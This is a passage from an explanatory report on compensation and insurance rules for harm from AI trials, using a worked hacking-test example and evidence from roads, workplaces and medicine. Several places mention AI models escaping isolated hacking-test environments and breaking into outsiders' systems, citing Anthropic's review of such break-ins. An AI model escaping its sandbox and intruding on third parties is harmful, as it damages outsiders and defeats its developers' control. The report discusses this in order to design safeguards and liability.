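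The British rule leaves the technical argument to two companies that can afford experts. Applied to AI trials, it would spare an injured pedestrian from having to work out whether the robot's maker, its operator or a software supplier caused the accident. But it covers only vehicles the government has recognised as able to drive themselves safely. That excludes prototypes on trial with a safety driver, which have the least proven software. They need ordinary motor insurance, and their victims may have to prove fault.

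### Whether a tester can buy cover

Mandatory insurance works only if insurers will sell it, and large American insurers have been withdrawing coverage for AI. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, which cover businesses that injure people or damage property. Regulators approved more than 80% of these requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, and the first exclusions took effect in January 2026.

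That month the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for the industry, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. Some insurers have sought broader exclusions of their own. *The coverage gap* reports that WR Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even in products that only contain it. That would plainly include a delivery robot. AIG also asked for permission to exclude AI claims but told a regulator it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions immediately, so a filing doesn't always mean that the insurer has withdrawn cover.

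Gregory Allen (2026) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes four government measures to build an AI insurance market in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. One idea in the paper is an incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Allen is mainly concerned with getting businesses to adopt AI, not with victims of tests. But a shortage of insurance would hit testers harder if cover were compulsory, because a company that nobody would insure could not run its trial.

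Specialist insurers have started to offer the missing cover. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers businesses sued over an AI tool that performs worse than expected. Such a policy suits a customer service chatbot with a known error rate better than it suits an experiment, since one purpose of a test is to find out how the system performs.

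The largest developers can buy some cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Cover of $300 million would pay for thousands of claims like the dental practice's, but not for a $1 billion disaster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates on things like incident data and standards. A government that made insurance compulsory in 2027 would have to set the minimum well below those limits.

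### A mutual insurer owned by AI developers

If ordinary insurers won't provide enough cover, the developers could insure each other. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it insures. It would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. Trout, Kvist and Dattani argue that courts are too slow and ill-equipped to do this work, and that most lawsuits end in settlements written by lawyers, without an expert investigation into what went wrong.

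Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sets standards for AI agents and arranges insurance for them. They could therefore profit if more AI companies needed insurance.

Mutual insurance for AI tests has a good precedent in shipping. Shipowners have run mutual clubs since the nineteenth century to cover claims by outsiders, and these clubs now insure most of the world's ocean-going ships. An AI mutual would have far fewer members. If it had five equal members and one member's test led to a $500 million claim, each would pay $100 million, including the four that had nothing to do with the test. Members would therefore have a strong reason to insist that the others take precautions, and they would understand the technology better than most insurers do.

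It also gives companies a reason to leave, or not to join. OpenAI would have to show its incident records to Anthropic and Google, which might use them to compete. Competition authorities might worry about rivals agreeing on how fast to run tests. Without strict liability, the members would share the costs of both disputing fault and paying victims.

### Missing loss data

The most common objection to compulsory insurance is that nobody can price it because historical data is lacking. A fund would struggle to set risk-rated levies for the same reason. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls this lack of data the core difficulty in insuring AI, and the European Parliament noted it in 2020.

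An insurer could learn little from the present numbers, as Anthropic's review of its hacking tests shows. Anthropic first found three break-ins, or about one in 47,000 runs, but a fourth found later made that rate uncertain, and the company has not said what the break-ins cost the victims. The rate also might not hold for the next model, which may be better at hacking.

Supporters can reply that a trial is easier to insure than a product on general sale. An insurer can limit a robot trial to ten machines, three streets and daylight hours, charge a cautious premium and revise it after a month. Strict liability also simplifies part of the calculation, because the insurer doesn't have to predict whether a court will find the tester careless. This argument is convincing for robots but much less so for hacking tests, where the insurer can check the barriers around the model but can't limit the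 damage if they fail.

### Small testers and the cost of cover

Compulsory insurance may also shut out small companies. At a premium of 2%, for example, $5 million of cover would cost $100,000. A large laboratory could easily pay that, but a three-person start-up might have to cancel its trial. Alternatives to insurance, such as California's proof of sufficient funds, don't help small companies because only rich ones can use them. Parliament said that uncertainty about risks should not make premiums so high that they obstruct research.

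One reply is that a start-up that can't afford to insure its test shouldn't run it on a public street. That is fair if the premium reflects the harm the test is likely to cause, but less fair if most of it reflects how little the insurer knows about the risk. A regulator could scale the required cover to the risk, as the clinical trial rules do, or buy a group policy for everyone in a regulatory sandbox. A public subsidy would also work if start-ups that took fewer precautions received less.

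Mark Geistfeld, a law professor, points to a different cost in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. Many people already have insurance that pays when they are hurt, such as health cover. If strict liability makes companies insure the same losses again, customers pay twice, once for their own policy and once through higher prices. They could end up worse off unless the added safety is worth more than the extra cost. This objection is weaker for people hurt in tests who were never the tester's customers. A pedestrian injured by a robot on trial doesn't pay the company's prices, and her health insurance won't replace all her lost wages.

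### Insurers as private regulators

Supporters like the idea that insurers would police tests. The Institute for Law & AI cites car insurers, which have supported safety training and devices that monitor driving. It argues that insurers do this because lower risk lets them offer cheaper policies, attract more customers and pay fewer claims. An insurer of a hacking test could refuse cover until the company disconnected the test environment from the internet, and could send someone to check.

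But an insurer is concerned with harm only if it leads to a claim, so it might make little effort to prevent intrusions that victims are unlikely to discover. Testers may also choose the least demanding insurer, and Parliament feared that operators would choose the cheapest policy over the best. A company that was refused cover might have nobody to appeal to, and outsiders might never see the insurer's standards. Public regulators could set and publish minimum precautions, and insurers could demand more.

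Insurance can also weaken precautions through moral hazard. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* argues that insurers can counter this by setting premiums according to risk, making the tester pay part of each loss, and overseeing the work directly. It concedes that these methods won't deal with shocks that hit many policyholders at once, or with sudden changes in liability law.

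### Limits that are too low

A minimum of $5 million would easily cover a broken wrist, but not the harm from a model shutting down a hospital's systems for a month. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that this also weakens the incentive to prevent harm, because even a large, insured company couldn't pay the full damages from a big enough disaster. One proposed remedy is punitive damages for accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. Another, published by Lawfare, would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for whatever one of them couldn't pay.

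Below that scale, how much victims can recover depends largely on whether the law limits the required insurance or the liability itself. California requires a manufacturer to show that it can cover $5 million in damages, but does not cap its liability at that amount. If its test car causes $8 million of harm for which it is liable, it owes the other $3 million from its own funds. Parliament's plan would have capped the tester's strict liability, however rich the tester was, and victims would have needed another legal claim to recover the rest.

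## How each model changes a tester's choices: a worked example

A compensation rule can affect whether a tester runs a test and how carefully. Economists have worked out how each rule changes these decisions, and one example can illustrate most of their reasoning.

Suppose a company wants to test an AI model's hacking ability. If the model escapes, it will cause $10 million of harm to outsiders. The chance of escape is 2% if the company takes no precautions and 1% if it spends $80,000 on isolating the test environment. The test results are worth $150,000 to the company.

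The precaution reduces the expected harm from $200,000 to $100,000, so it is worth its $80,000 cost. But even a careful test costs society $180,000, counting the precaution and the remaining expected harm. If only the company benefits, the test is worth less than that, so the company shouldn't run it.

Under the negligence formula, a precaution is worth taking if P × L > B, where P is the chance of an escape, L is the loss from an escape and B is the cost of the precaution. In this example, the precaution lowers the chance of an escape from P₀ to P₁ but doesn't remove it, so it is worth taking if (P₀ − P₁) × L > B. A test with the precaution is worth running if its value is more than B + P₁ × L.

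### What the company does under each rule

Assume for now that the company can pay any claim, that every victim with a right to compensation gets it, and that courts and insurers know the risks. Insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out, and the flat levy is $50,000 per test. The company compares its expected cost under each rule with the $150,000 the results are worth.

| Rule | Cost with the precaution | Cost without it | What the company does |
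|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | $80,000 | $200,000 | Runs the test with the precaution |
| Strict liability | $180,000 | $200,000 | Cancels the test |
| Tax-paid fund | $80,000 | $0 | Runs the test without the precaution |
| Fund with a flat levy | $130,000 | $50,000 | Runs the test without the precaution |
| Strict liability, risk-rated insurance | $180,000 | $200,000 | Cancels the test |
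| Strict liability, insurer can't observe care | $280,000 | $200,000 | Cancels the test |

Under fault-based liability, a careful company owes nothing, so spending $80,000 on precautions saves it $200,000 in expected claims. But the company ignores the remaining $100,000 of expected harm, so it runs a test that loses society $30,000 on average. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained this weakness in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A driver who always takes proper care never has to pay for an accident, so he will drive on a whim, even though every trip puts pedestrians at some risk.

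Courts mostly consider how carefully somebody did something, not whether it was worth doing, although a court could instead decide that running the test at all was careless. One possible reason, according to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), is that courts would find it hard to work out the right amount of an activity. To judge whether an AI test was worth running, a court would have to know what the results were worth to the company, which would have an incentive to exaggerate.

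Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm, so it cancels the test, which is the right decision for society. It would also make the right decision if the results were worth $250,000. It would then run the test and take the precaution, because being careful would cost it $20,000 less than being careless.

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts are wrong to limit strict liability to uncommon activities. The figures here support his argument, because one careful test of this kind leaves society $30,000 worse off on average, so 1,000 of them would leave it $30 million worse off.

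A tax-paid fund compensates the victims but gives the company no reason to prevent the harm, because the precaution would cost it $80,000 and save it nothing. A flat levy doesn't encourage the precaution either, because the company pays $50,000 with or without it. The size of the levy does affect whether the test runs. If every test were as dangerous as this one, the fund would need $200,000 per test and the company would cancel its test. If most tests are harmless, the levy is low enough for the dangerous one to go ahead.

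These results leave out fines, bad publicity and the company's own ethical concerns, any of which might lead it to take the precaution anyway. Estimating how much real organisations respond to liability requires evidence from other fields.

Risk-rated insurance gives the same result as strict liability without insurance, because the premium is $100,000 with the precaution and $200,000 without it. If the insurer can't observe the precaution, a fully insured company has no reason to spend $80,000 on it, a problem known as moral hazard. The insurer expects this and charges everyone $200,000. The company in the example cancels its test, but it would also cancel a test worth $190,000, which would have been worth running with the precaution. It would run a test worth $250,000, but without the precaution.

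Insurers often respond to moral hazard by making the customer bear part of each loss. That would be hard here because the $80,000 precaution removes only a 1% chance of a $10 million loss, so the company would have to bear more than $8 million of that loss for the precaution to be worth its cost to the company. If the precaution cost $10,000, the company would need to bear just over $1 million.

### When the company can't pay

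Now suppose the company has only $6 million and no insurance, so it treats a $10 million claim like a $6 million one.

Under strict liability, the precaution would reduce the company's expected payments from $120,000 to $60,000. That $60,000 saving is less than the precaution's $80,000 cost, so the company skips it. The company still runs the test, because it expects to gain $150,000 and pay out $120,000. Under fault-based liability, the precaution would save the company the whole $120,000, so it would take the precaution and run the test.

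If the company's assets, A, are less than the harm, strict liability makes the precaution worthwhile only if (P₀ − P₁) × A > B, which means assets above $8 million. Fault-based liability requires only that P₀ × A > B, which means assets above $4 million. The threshold is lower because taking care frees a company from liability altogether under a fault-based rule, but only makes liability less likely under a strict one. Shavell (1986) reached the same conclusion in general form in *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

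This advantage doesn't make fault-based liability better for every tester. Under strict liability, a company with more than $7.5 million would cancel the test in the example, which is the best outcome. The $8 million threshold matters for tests valuable enough to run. If the company has between $4 million and $7.5 million, fault-based liability does better because it leads the company to run a careful test, which loses society $30,000, while strict liability leads to a careless one, which loses $50,000. Below $4 million, the company runs a careless test under either rule.

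The lower threshold for fault-based liability also depends on the assumption that a careless company pays for every escape. In a real negligence claim, the company would owe nothing for the half of escapes in this example that would have happened even with the precaution. If courts could identify those escapes, being careful would save the company only as much as it does under strict liability, and the threshold would rise to $8 million. Shavell assumes the company pays for every escape mainly because courts often can't tell which ones the precaution would have prevented.

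When a court can't tell whether the precaution would have prevented a particular escape, the result may depend on the standard of proof. Here the chance that it would have is exactly 50%. A victim who must show that prevention was more likely than not would lose every time, so the company would have no reason to take the precaution. If the court instead awarded half of each loss, a careless company with ample assets would expect to pay $100,000, and the precaution would again be worthwhile.

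*On the Judgment Proof Problem* challenges Shavell's ranking of the two rules by showing that strict liability can produce more care when precautions cost money. Shavell's model treated care as an effort that left the company's assets untouched. A company that an accident would bankrupt gives up a little less by spending on a precaution, because it would lose that money anyway if the accident happened. The effect is small when accidents are rare. In the example, it lowers the threshold for strict liability only from $8 million to $7.92 million.

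### When victims don't get paid

A rich company may also have too little reason to take care if victims don't notice the harm or can't prove their case. Under fault-based liability, a careless company expects to pay $200,000 if every victim succeeds, but only $60,000 if 30% do. The precaution is worthwhile for the company only if more than 40% of victims succeed under fault-based liability, or more than 80% under strict liability. As with assets, the 40% threshold rises to 80% if the company pays only for escapes that the precaution would have prevented.

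However, fewer victims are likely to succeed under a fault-based rule, because they have more to prove. Suppose 90% could identify the company and show that its model caused the harm, but only a third of those could also prove carelessness. Then 90% of victims would succeed under strict liability, which would be enough to make the company take care in any test worth running. Only 30% would succeed under fault-based liability, which would not be enough.

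Few victims of hacking tests may ever seek compensation, since some of those harmed in 2026 learned of the harm only because the tester told them. If only one victim in five discovers what happened, neither rule gives the company enough reason to pay for the precaution.

Limited assets make this worse. A company with $6 million would normally take the precaution under fault-based liability. If only 60% of victims win their claims, it has the same incentive as a company with $3.6 million that always has to pay, so it skips the precaution.

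Courts could make up for missing claims by raising the damages in successful ones. If half of the victims succeed, each could receive twice their loss, so that the company expects to pay for all the harm it causes. Shavell recommends this where wrongdoers often escape liability, but the company in the example would need $20 million to pay a single award. The court would also have to estimate how many victims never came forward.

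Courts can also misjudge whether a company was careful. If they sometimes blame careful companies, testers may spend too much on precautions to avoid being blamed. Such mistakes also make testing more expensive, but the company in the example would cancel its test only if courts blamed it after more than 70% of escapes despite its care. If courts don't realise that a reasonable tester would have isolated the environment, the company can skip that precaution and owe nothing. Neither mistake matters under strict liability, because courts don't have to decide whether the company was careful.

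The example also assumes that only the tester can reduce the risk, but victims can too, and courts can encourage them to take care by reducing awards to those who don't. Shavell proved, however, that no liability rule based only on care and harm can give both sides the right incentives for how much of an activity to do. The loss should fall on the side that can adjust more easily. Outsiders can hardly avoid a hacking test they have never heard of, which favours strict liability for the tester.

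### How insurance and recourse can restore the incentive

Compulsory insurance can solve the problem of a company with too few assets to pay a claim. A start-up with $500,000 can lose only that amount to a $10 million claim, but if it must buy $10 million of cover before the test, it faces the same premiums as a rich laboratory. With risk rating, it pays $100,000 if it takes the precaution and $200,000 if it doesn't. It therefore cancels the test in the example, but would run a more valuable test and take the precaution.

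Under strict liability, the minimum cover would have to be above $8 million for the precaution to reduce a start-up's premium by more than it costs. If the minimum were $5 million, as it is for driverless car tests in California, the precaution would reduce the premium by only $50,000.

A start-up must also be able to afford the premium. Suppose its test is worth $300,000 but it has only $60,000 in cash. Requiring full cover would stop a worthwhile test unless the start-up could borrow against its future profits. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, makes this point about firms in general, and compares compulsory insurance with a rule that people must own a minimum amount before doing something risky. This rule would exclude careful start-ups that could pay a premium but don't have $10 million. Shavell finds that the best insurance requirement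 is better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe care. If they can't, either could be better, because insurance weakens the incentive to take care.

Real insurance also costs more than the claims it pays. *Efficient liability law with costly insurance* (Franzoni, 2025) says insurers often add 30% to 40%. If they add that to expected claims, the premium for a careful test rises from $100,000 to between $130,000 and $140,000. A company might then cancel a test worth $200,000, even though the precaution and the expected harm total only $180,000. Letting rich companies prove they can pay claims from their own funds avoids some of this extra cost.

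Insurance premiums don't reflect harm to victims who never claim. If only half of victims claim successfully, the insurer expects to pay half as much and charges $50,000 with the precaution or $100,000 without it. The precaution would save the company $50,000 in premiums, which is less than it costs, so the company runs the test without it.

A risk-rated levy can do better here because the fund can base it on the expected harm, whether or not anyone claims. The company would pay $100,000 for a careful test and $200,000 for a careless one, so it would cancel the test even if no victim ever discovered an escape. A start-up without $10 million could also pay the levy. However, the fund has to estimate the risk in advance, despite the lack of loss data, whereas a court applying strict liability only has to value the harm that occurred.

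A fund that can't set accurate levies can instead seek recourse from careless companies. If it recovers the full $10 million, companies have the same incentives as under fault-based liability, so the company takes the precaution but still runs the test. Suppose victims would prove carelessness in 30% of cases and the fund, with its greater experience, in 60%. On the simpler assumption about causation, the company would take the precaution only if it expected the fund, rather than victims, to bring the claim.

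An insurer that can't check the test environment beforehand can similarly use recourse against a company that left out the promised isolation, but this doesn't help if the company lacks the assets to pay.

### Tests that help other people

The example has so far assumed that only the company benefits from the test. Suppose instead that the company would publish the results, which would be worth $50,000 to other developers. The test would then be worth $200,000 in total, more than the $180,000 cost of running it carefully. Under strict liability, the company would still cancel the test, because its own benefit is only $150,000.

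Under fault-based liability, the company could run this test, but only because the rule leaves out both the remaining harm and the benefit to others. The company could also run it if the results stayed secret and helped nobody else.

A better solution is to keep strict liability and pay the company for publishing. With a $40,000 grant, the test would be worth $190,000 to the company, which would run it and take the precaution. If the government instead halved the company's liability, the test would cost the company $130,000 with the precaution and $100,000 without it. The company would run the test without the precaution, and the expected harm would cancel out the whole benefit. The same objection applies even more strongly to Truby's proposal to suspend liability during sandbox tests.

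### Companies that skip the test

A company that cancels a test may still release the system. Suppose the test would also reveal a flaw that, if missed, would cause $400,000 of expected harm to outsiders after release. If strict liability applies to both the test and the released system, finding the flaw saves the company $400,000. The test is then worth $550,000 to the company, which runs it with the precaution.

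If strict liability applies only to the test, the company may expect to pay for none of the harm after release. It would then cancel the test to avoid a $30,000 loss, leaving outsiders to bear the $400,000 in harm. Strict liability for tests could therefore make people less safe if the law is more lenient after release. In the EU, this danger is smaller for injuries than for a company's copied data, because the Product Liability Directive covers injuries after release but doesn't cover that data.

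A regulator could also make testing compulsory. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models this with one developer, which chooses how novel an algorithm to build. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its harm to others is less certain. The developer can release the algorithm without testing it, or try it on a small group of users before deciding whether to release it to everyone. The developer suffers only as much of the harm as any other member of the public, so without regulation it tests too rarely and releases some algorithms that do more harm than good.

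A developer that must pay for all the harm makes the right decisions without further rules. But a company can't pay more than it has, so Guerreiro and colleagues also considered a developer whose payments can't exceed its sales revenue. This developer may skip the test and release the algorithm to everyone, because it ignores any harm from a disaster above that limit.

In the model, once compulsory testing has shown the developer the true harm, even limited liability stops it from releasing a harmful algorithm, because the payments would take away its profit. The main drawback is that testing delays some algorithms that are safe enough for immediate release. Guerreiro and colleagues consider this drawback minor if testing takes up a small part of the product's life.

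That result assumes that a test on even a tiny group of users reveals the harm completely. The test therefore harms almost nobody, so the model is a poor guide to hacking tests that can injure outsiders.

The latest version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, May 2026) drops these assumptions and reaches a different conclusion. In its model, a larger test is more likely to produce information but exposes people to more harm, and some uncertainty remains afterwards. Developers may also be more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe their beliefs.

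Liability works less well on optimists because they underestimate what they will have to pay. Suppose the company in the hacking example wrongly believes that the chance of an escape is 0.5% without the precaution and 0.25% with it. It thinks the precaution would save only $25,000 in claims, so it doesn't spend $80,000 on it. It runs the test even under strict liability, because it expects only $50,000 in claims. Risk-rated insurance could correct this, because the premium would be based on the insurer's estimate of the risk.

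But Guerreiro and colleagues find that charges based on somebody else's estimate of the harm don't fully solve the problem. An optimistic developer also overestimates its profit after the test, so it tests on too many people. They recommend that the regulator limit the size of the test and then use the results to decide whether to approve the system. This policy gives the best outcome in their model even without liability. However, they judge outcomes by the regulator's beliefs, so the model can't show what happens if the regulator is wrong.

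The 2026 model also treats the algorithm's design as fixed. In the earlier version, the developer chose how novel the algorithm would be, and regulatory approval alone did not stop the developer from building algorithms that were too risky. This is a reason to keep liability even when a regulator approves each release.

Both versions treat a test as a limited release to users. The newer paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example. The developer decides how many people take part in the test, but not how carefully to run it. The models therefore don't show which rule would lead a company to spend $80,000 on isolating a hacking test, or whether the people harmed by an escape would be paid.

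## What other fields show about deterrence

Economic theory predicts that people take less care when they no longer have to pay for the harm they cause, but not how much less. The best evidence comes from roads, workplaces and hospitals, where governments changed who pays for accidents and researchers counted the accidents before and after. Limiting drivers' liability seems to have caused a small rise in road deaths, and making employers buy insurance priced by risk seems to have prevented deaths at work. Researchers have struggled to show that malpractice lawsuits make patients safer.

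Much of this evidence is disputed. In *Does Tort Deter?* (2021), van Rooij and Brownlee examined the main reviews of the research. In every field except company directors' liability to their shareholders, they found no conclusive evidence either that liability deters or that it doesn't.

### Road deaths under no-fault insurance

Sixteen US states adopted no-fault car insurance between 1971 and 1976, under which injured drivers claimed from their own insurers and could sue only in more serious cases. About 70% of accident victims in no-fault states had no right to sue, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal.

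From 1982 to 1994, states with no-fault insurance had about 15% fewer road deaths per mile driven than other states. The insurance may not be the reason, because these states also had less speeding and drinking, fewer miles driven on dangerous rural roads and better emergency services. Any estimate of its effect on deaths therefore depends on how well the researchers allowed for these differences.

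In *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001) also allowed for the possibility that accident rates influenced which states chose no-fault. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) compared no-fault states with states that required insurance but still let victims sue, because most states that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time. David Loughran, in a study for the research organisation RAND, compared accident trends in the 16 states with trends elsewhere. In *Three Essays on Insurance*, Ghazal (2008) studied the same question in Canada and summarised the earlier results, including the figures given here for Cummins and colleagues.

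| Study | Place and period | Effect of no-fault on fatal accidents or deaths | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummins and colleagues | All US states, 1968–94 | Up about 7% or 13–14%, depending on the measure of no-fault | The estimate doubles with a different measure |
| Cohen and Dehejia | All US states and Washington, DC, 1970–98 | Up about 6% | The effect is smaller and not statistically significant in the years around each change |
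| Loughran | US states, 1967–89 | No detectable change | The study could have missed a small effect |
| Ghazal | Seven Canadian provinces, over about 30 years | Up about 5% | Only three provinces kept fault-based rules for comparison |

The American studies' results differ less than the table suggests. Loughran didn't find a change when states adopted no-fault. When Cohen and Dehejia limited their data to a few years around each change in the law, they couldn't rule out zero effect either. A comparison over a few years gives other causes less time to affect the results, but it includes fewer accidents, and drivers may take years to notice that the law has changed. A comparison over several decades includes plenty of accidents, but states' accident rates can also diverge for reasons unrelated to insurance.

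The laws also varied in strictness. Some states set the threshold for suing so low that most injured people could still go to court. Cohen and Dehejia found more deaths where the threshold was higher, as one would expect if lawsuits discourage careless driving.

Ghazal found a similar pattern in Canada. Fatal accidents rose by 6.29% in Quebec and Manitoba, where drivers can't be sued over injuries at all, and by 4.11% in Saskatchewan, which had a partial no-fault scheme. They did not change significantly in Ontario, where people with severe enough injuries can still sue. Quebec's reform also introduced flat premiums for injury cover, so dangerous drivers paid no more than safe ones. The loss of lawsuits may therefore not explain the whole increase there.

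A reasonable estimate from this evidence is that deaths rise by about 5%, although the true effect could be zero. Cohen and Dehejia's estimate of 6% would mean 2,400 to 3,200 extra deaths a year across the United States.

Road studies also suggest that compulsory insurance may weaken deterrence. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that road deaths rise by 2% for each percentage point of drivers who become insured, because they then have less to lose from an accident. But when they looked directly at states that made insurance compulsory, they found no clear increase in deaths. One possible reason is that the remaining uninsured drivers became more careful, since an accident could now expose them as lawbreakers. *On the Road Again* found that death rates were higher after US states raised the minimum amount of cover between 1982 and 2006.

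These results show moral hazard, which risk rating is meant to reduce. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Cummins and his co-authors suggested keeping no-fault insurance but charging drivers with bad records much more. An insurer can watch an AI tester more closely than it can watch a driver, because it can inspect the test environment and read the logs. If it doesn't make these checks, requiring more cover could make testers less careful, as it may have done with drivers.

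### Deaths at work under workers' compensation

Workers' compensation resembles strict liability with mandatory insurance. In most US states, the employer's insurer compensates an injured worker regardless of who was at fault, and in return the worker gives up the right to sue the employer. The premium depends on how dangerous the work is and, for larger employers, on past claims.

In *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (1989), Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that job death rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. They used survey data from 1982 and federal figures on deaths at work. Higher benefits raise employers' premiums, and this incentive to prevent deaths seems to have outweighed any carelessness the benefits encouraged. But no state had abolished the system, so they had to infer what would happen without it from differences in how generous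 it was.

The economic historian Price Fishback found that fatal accident rates in coal mines rose when US states replaced negligence law with workers' compensation in the early twentieth century. Miners worked in scattered underground rooms with little supervision, and many earned more by cutting more coal. Employers may have found it cheaper to pay for accidents than to supervise everyone, while miners had less to lose from taking risks because they would be better compensated for an accident. The economist James Chelius found that deaths from machinery fell after the same change in the law. Unlike mine employers, factory owners could reduce the danger by putting guards on machines, without relying on workers' caution.

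AI tests are more like factory machinery than coal mining in this respect. A pedestrian can do little to avoid a badly designed delivery robot, so more generous compensation is unlikely to make her careless. The tester controls the robot's speed, brakes and route, so a higher premium for a dangerous trial would fall on the company that can make it safer.

Employers also find ways to avoid risk-rated premiums. Makowsky and Bacon (2023) studied American accident investigations and found evidence that many employers classify workers under safer jobs than the ones they do. When workers' compensation became more expensive, employers raised the extra pay workers got for risking death in tasks outside their official duties. An AI developer could similarly describe a hacking test as a routine evaluation, and an insurer without technical staff might not notice.

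Workers' compensation is also only one of the costs that push employers towards safety. Workers demand higher pay for dangerous jobs, and Econlib's *Job Safety* puts this extra pay at about $245 billion a year in 2004 dollars. *What's Keeping American Workers Safe?* gives $26 billion for workers' compensation premiums in 2001 and $149 million for federal safety fines in 2002. These totals don't show how much each payment improves safety, because employers would pay some of these costs however careful they were. A company that makes its robot trial safer for strangers doesn't save anything on their wages, so a compensation rule would have to supply an incentive that employers partly get from the labour market.

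### Medical care when patients can't sue

Many US states limit what patients can win in malpractice lawsuits, which lets researchers check whether care gets worse when doctors and hospitals face smaller claims. Van Rooij and Brownlee describe a 2019 review that included eight studies of limits on compensation for harm such as pain and suffering. Six found no link between the limits and the quality of care. One of the other two found that deaths among patients aged 45 to 65 fell after states introduced the limits, whereas deterrence theory predicts a rise.

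In a 2019 study, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found a cleaner comparison in the US military. Service members could not sue over treatment in military hospitals, but their families could, and so could service members treated in civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber found that hospital care cost about 5% less when patients couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to their health. Much of the difference came from diagnostic tests, which suggests that doctors order some tests mainly to protect themselves in court.

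This is good evidence that liability leads to wasteful precautions but weaker evidence that it doesn't improve safety. When relatives sue over care in a military hospital, the defendant is the US government, so the doctor doesn't pay damages. Part of the study therefore compares patients whose doctors wouldn't have paid either way.

A later study by Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black did find signs of deterrence. They followed hospitals in five states that limited malpractice compensation between 2003 and 2005, and counted avoidable problems such as infections and surgical injuries. Patient safety in those states gradually got worse than in states that hadn't changed their laws. A gradual change is plausible because hospitals don't abandon their safety routines immediately, but it also leaves more time for other differences between the states to affect the results.

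No-fault schemes for birth injuries are weak evidence of how a similar fund would affect how carefully AI developers run tests. Virginia and Florida set up schemes in the late 1980s for babies who suffer severe brain injuries during birth. Each accepts roughly a dozen children or fewer in a typical year, out of about 100,000 births in Virginia and more than 200,000 in Florida. Even a large change in how carefully doctors delivered babies would be hard to detect in such small numbers. Doctors in Florida's scheme have paid a flat $5,000 a year, regardless of their safety record. They still answer to their hospitals and the state licensing board, so the lack of a visible effect on doctors' care wouldn't show that a flat levy is safe in an industry with less supervision.

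Overall, the medical research provides only weak evidence that fault-based liability makes professionals more careful. Malpractice insurers usually pay the damages and often give little weight to a doctor's record when setting premiums. An AI developer that had to pay its own claims would have more reason to respond to the threat of liability than most doctors do.

### Whether liability stops useful experiments

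Liability can also make companies give up useful work. Tran cites the vaccine makers' exit in the 1980s as a warning. According to the US Supreme Court's 2011 ruling on vaccine lawsuits, manufacturers faced only nine lawsuits over the combined vaccine from 1978 to 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Lederle, the one US manufacturer that stayed, estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

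Many of these lawsuits blamed the vaccine for permanent brain damage, but later research did not support that claim. So manufacturers were leaving the market partly because they might have to pay for harm their product hadn't caused. An AI tester could face a similar problem if courts or a fund blamed it for intrusions that ordinary criminals had carried out. This is more a reason to be careful about presuming that a test caused the harm than a reason to excuse testers from paying when it did.

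Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied another case of companies leaving a market, this time suppliers of materials for medical implants. Around 1990, patients with failed jaw implants began suing DuPont, which had supplied the implant maker with small amounts of Teflon. The implant maker had gone bankrupt, and DuPont had plenty of money. DuPont won most of the cases, but it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that patents for new implants fell by about a third compared with patents for other medical devices.

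Patents are an imperfect measure, since some of the missing inventions might have been dangerous or useless. Even so, the timing and the comparison with other devices make this some of the strongest evidence that liability can hold back innovation. The damage came from lawsuits against suppliers that earned very little from implants and could easily leave the market. A cloud company that rents out computers for AI tests might be in DuPont's position, and could refuse to host risky tests if victims could sue it whenever the tester ran out of money. Congress protected suppliers of implant materials in 1998 while leaving implant makers liable, and a law on AI tests could similarly protect suppliers that had no control over the test. Mandatory insurance would also help, because victims would have less reason to look for another company that could pay them.

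Other research suggests that liability sometimes encourages innovation. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found that US states that limited doctors' liability saw fewer patents for medical devices, possibly because doctors had less reason to buy equipment that reduced mistakes. Viscusi and Moore found that manufacturers spent more on research as their liability costs rose from low to moderate levels, but less when the costs were very high. A developer that had to pay for escapes might similarly spend more on better test environments.

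Liability has had no visible effect on AI so far, as Tran acknowledges. This counts against predictions that any liability would drive developers away, but it doesn't show how they would react to frequent claims, because so few people have tried to claim. Vaccine makers also stayed in the market when they had faced only nine lawsuits. Tran also wrote in 2025 that AI hadn't produced real cases pressing enough to require immediate reform, but the incidents of 2026 have weakened that part of the argument.

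### Which findings carry over to AI tests

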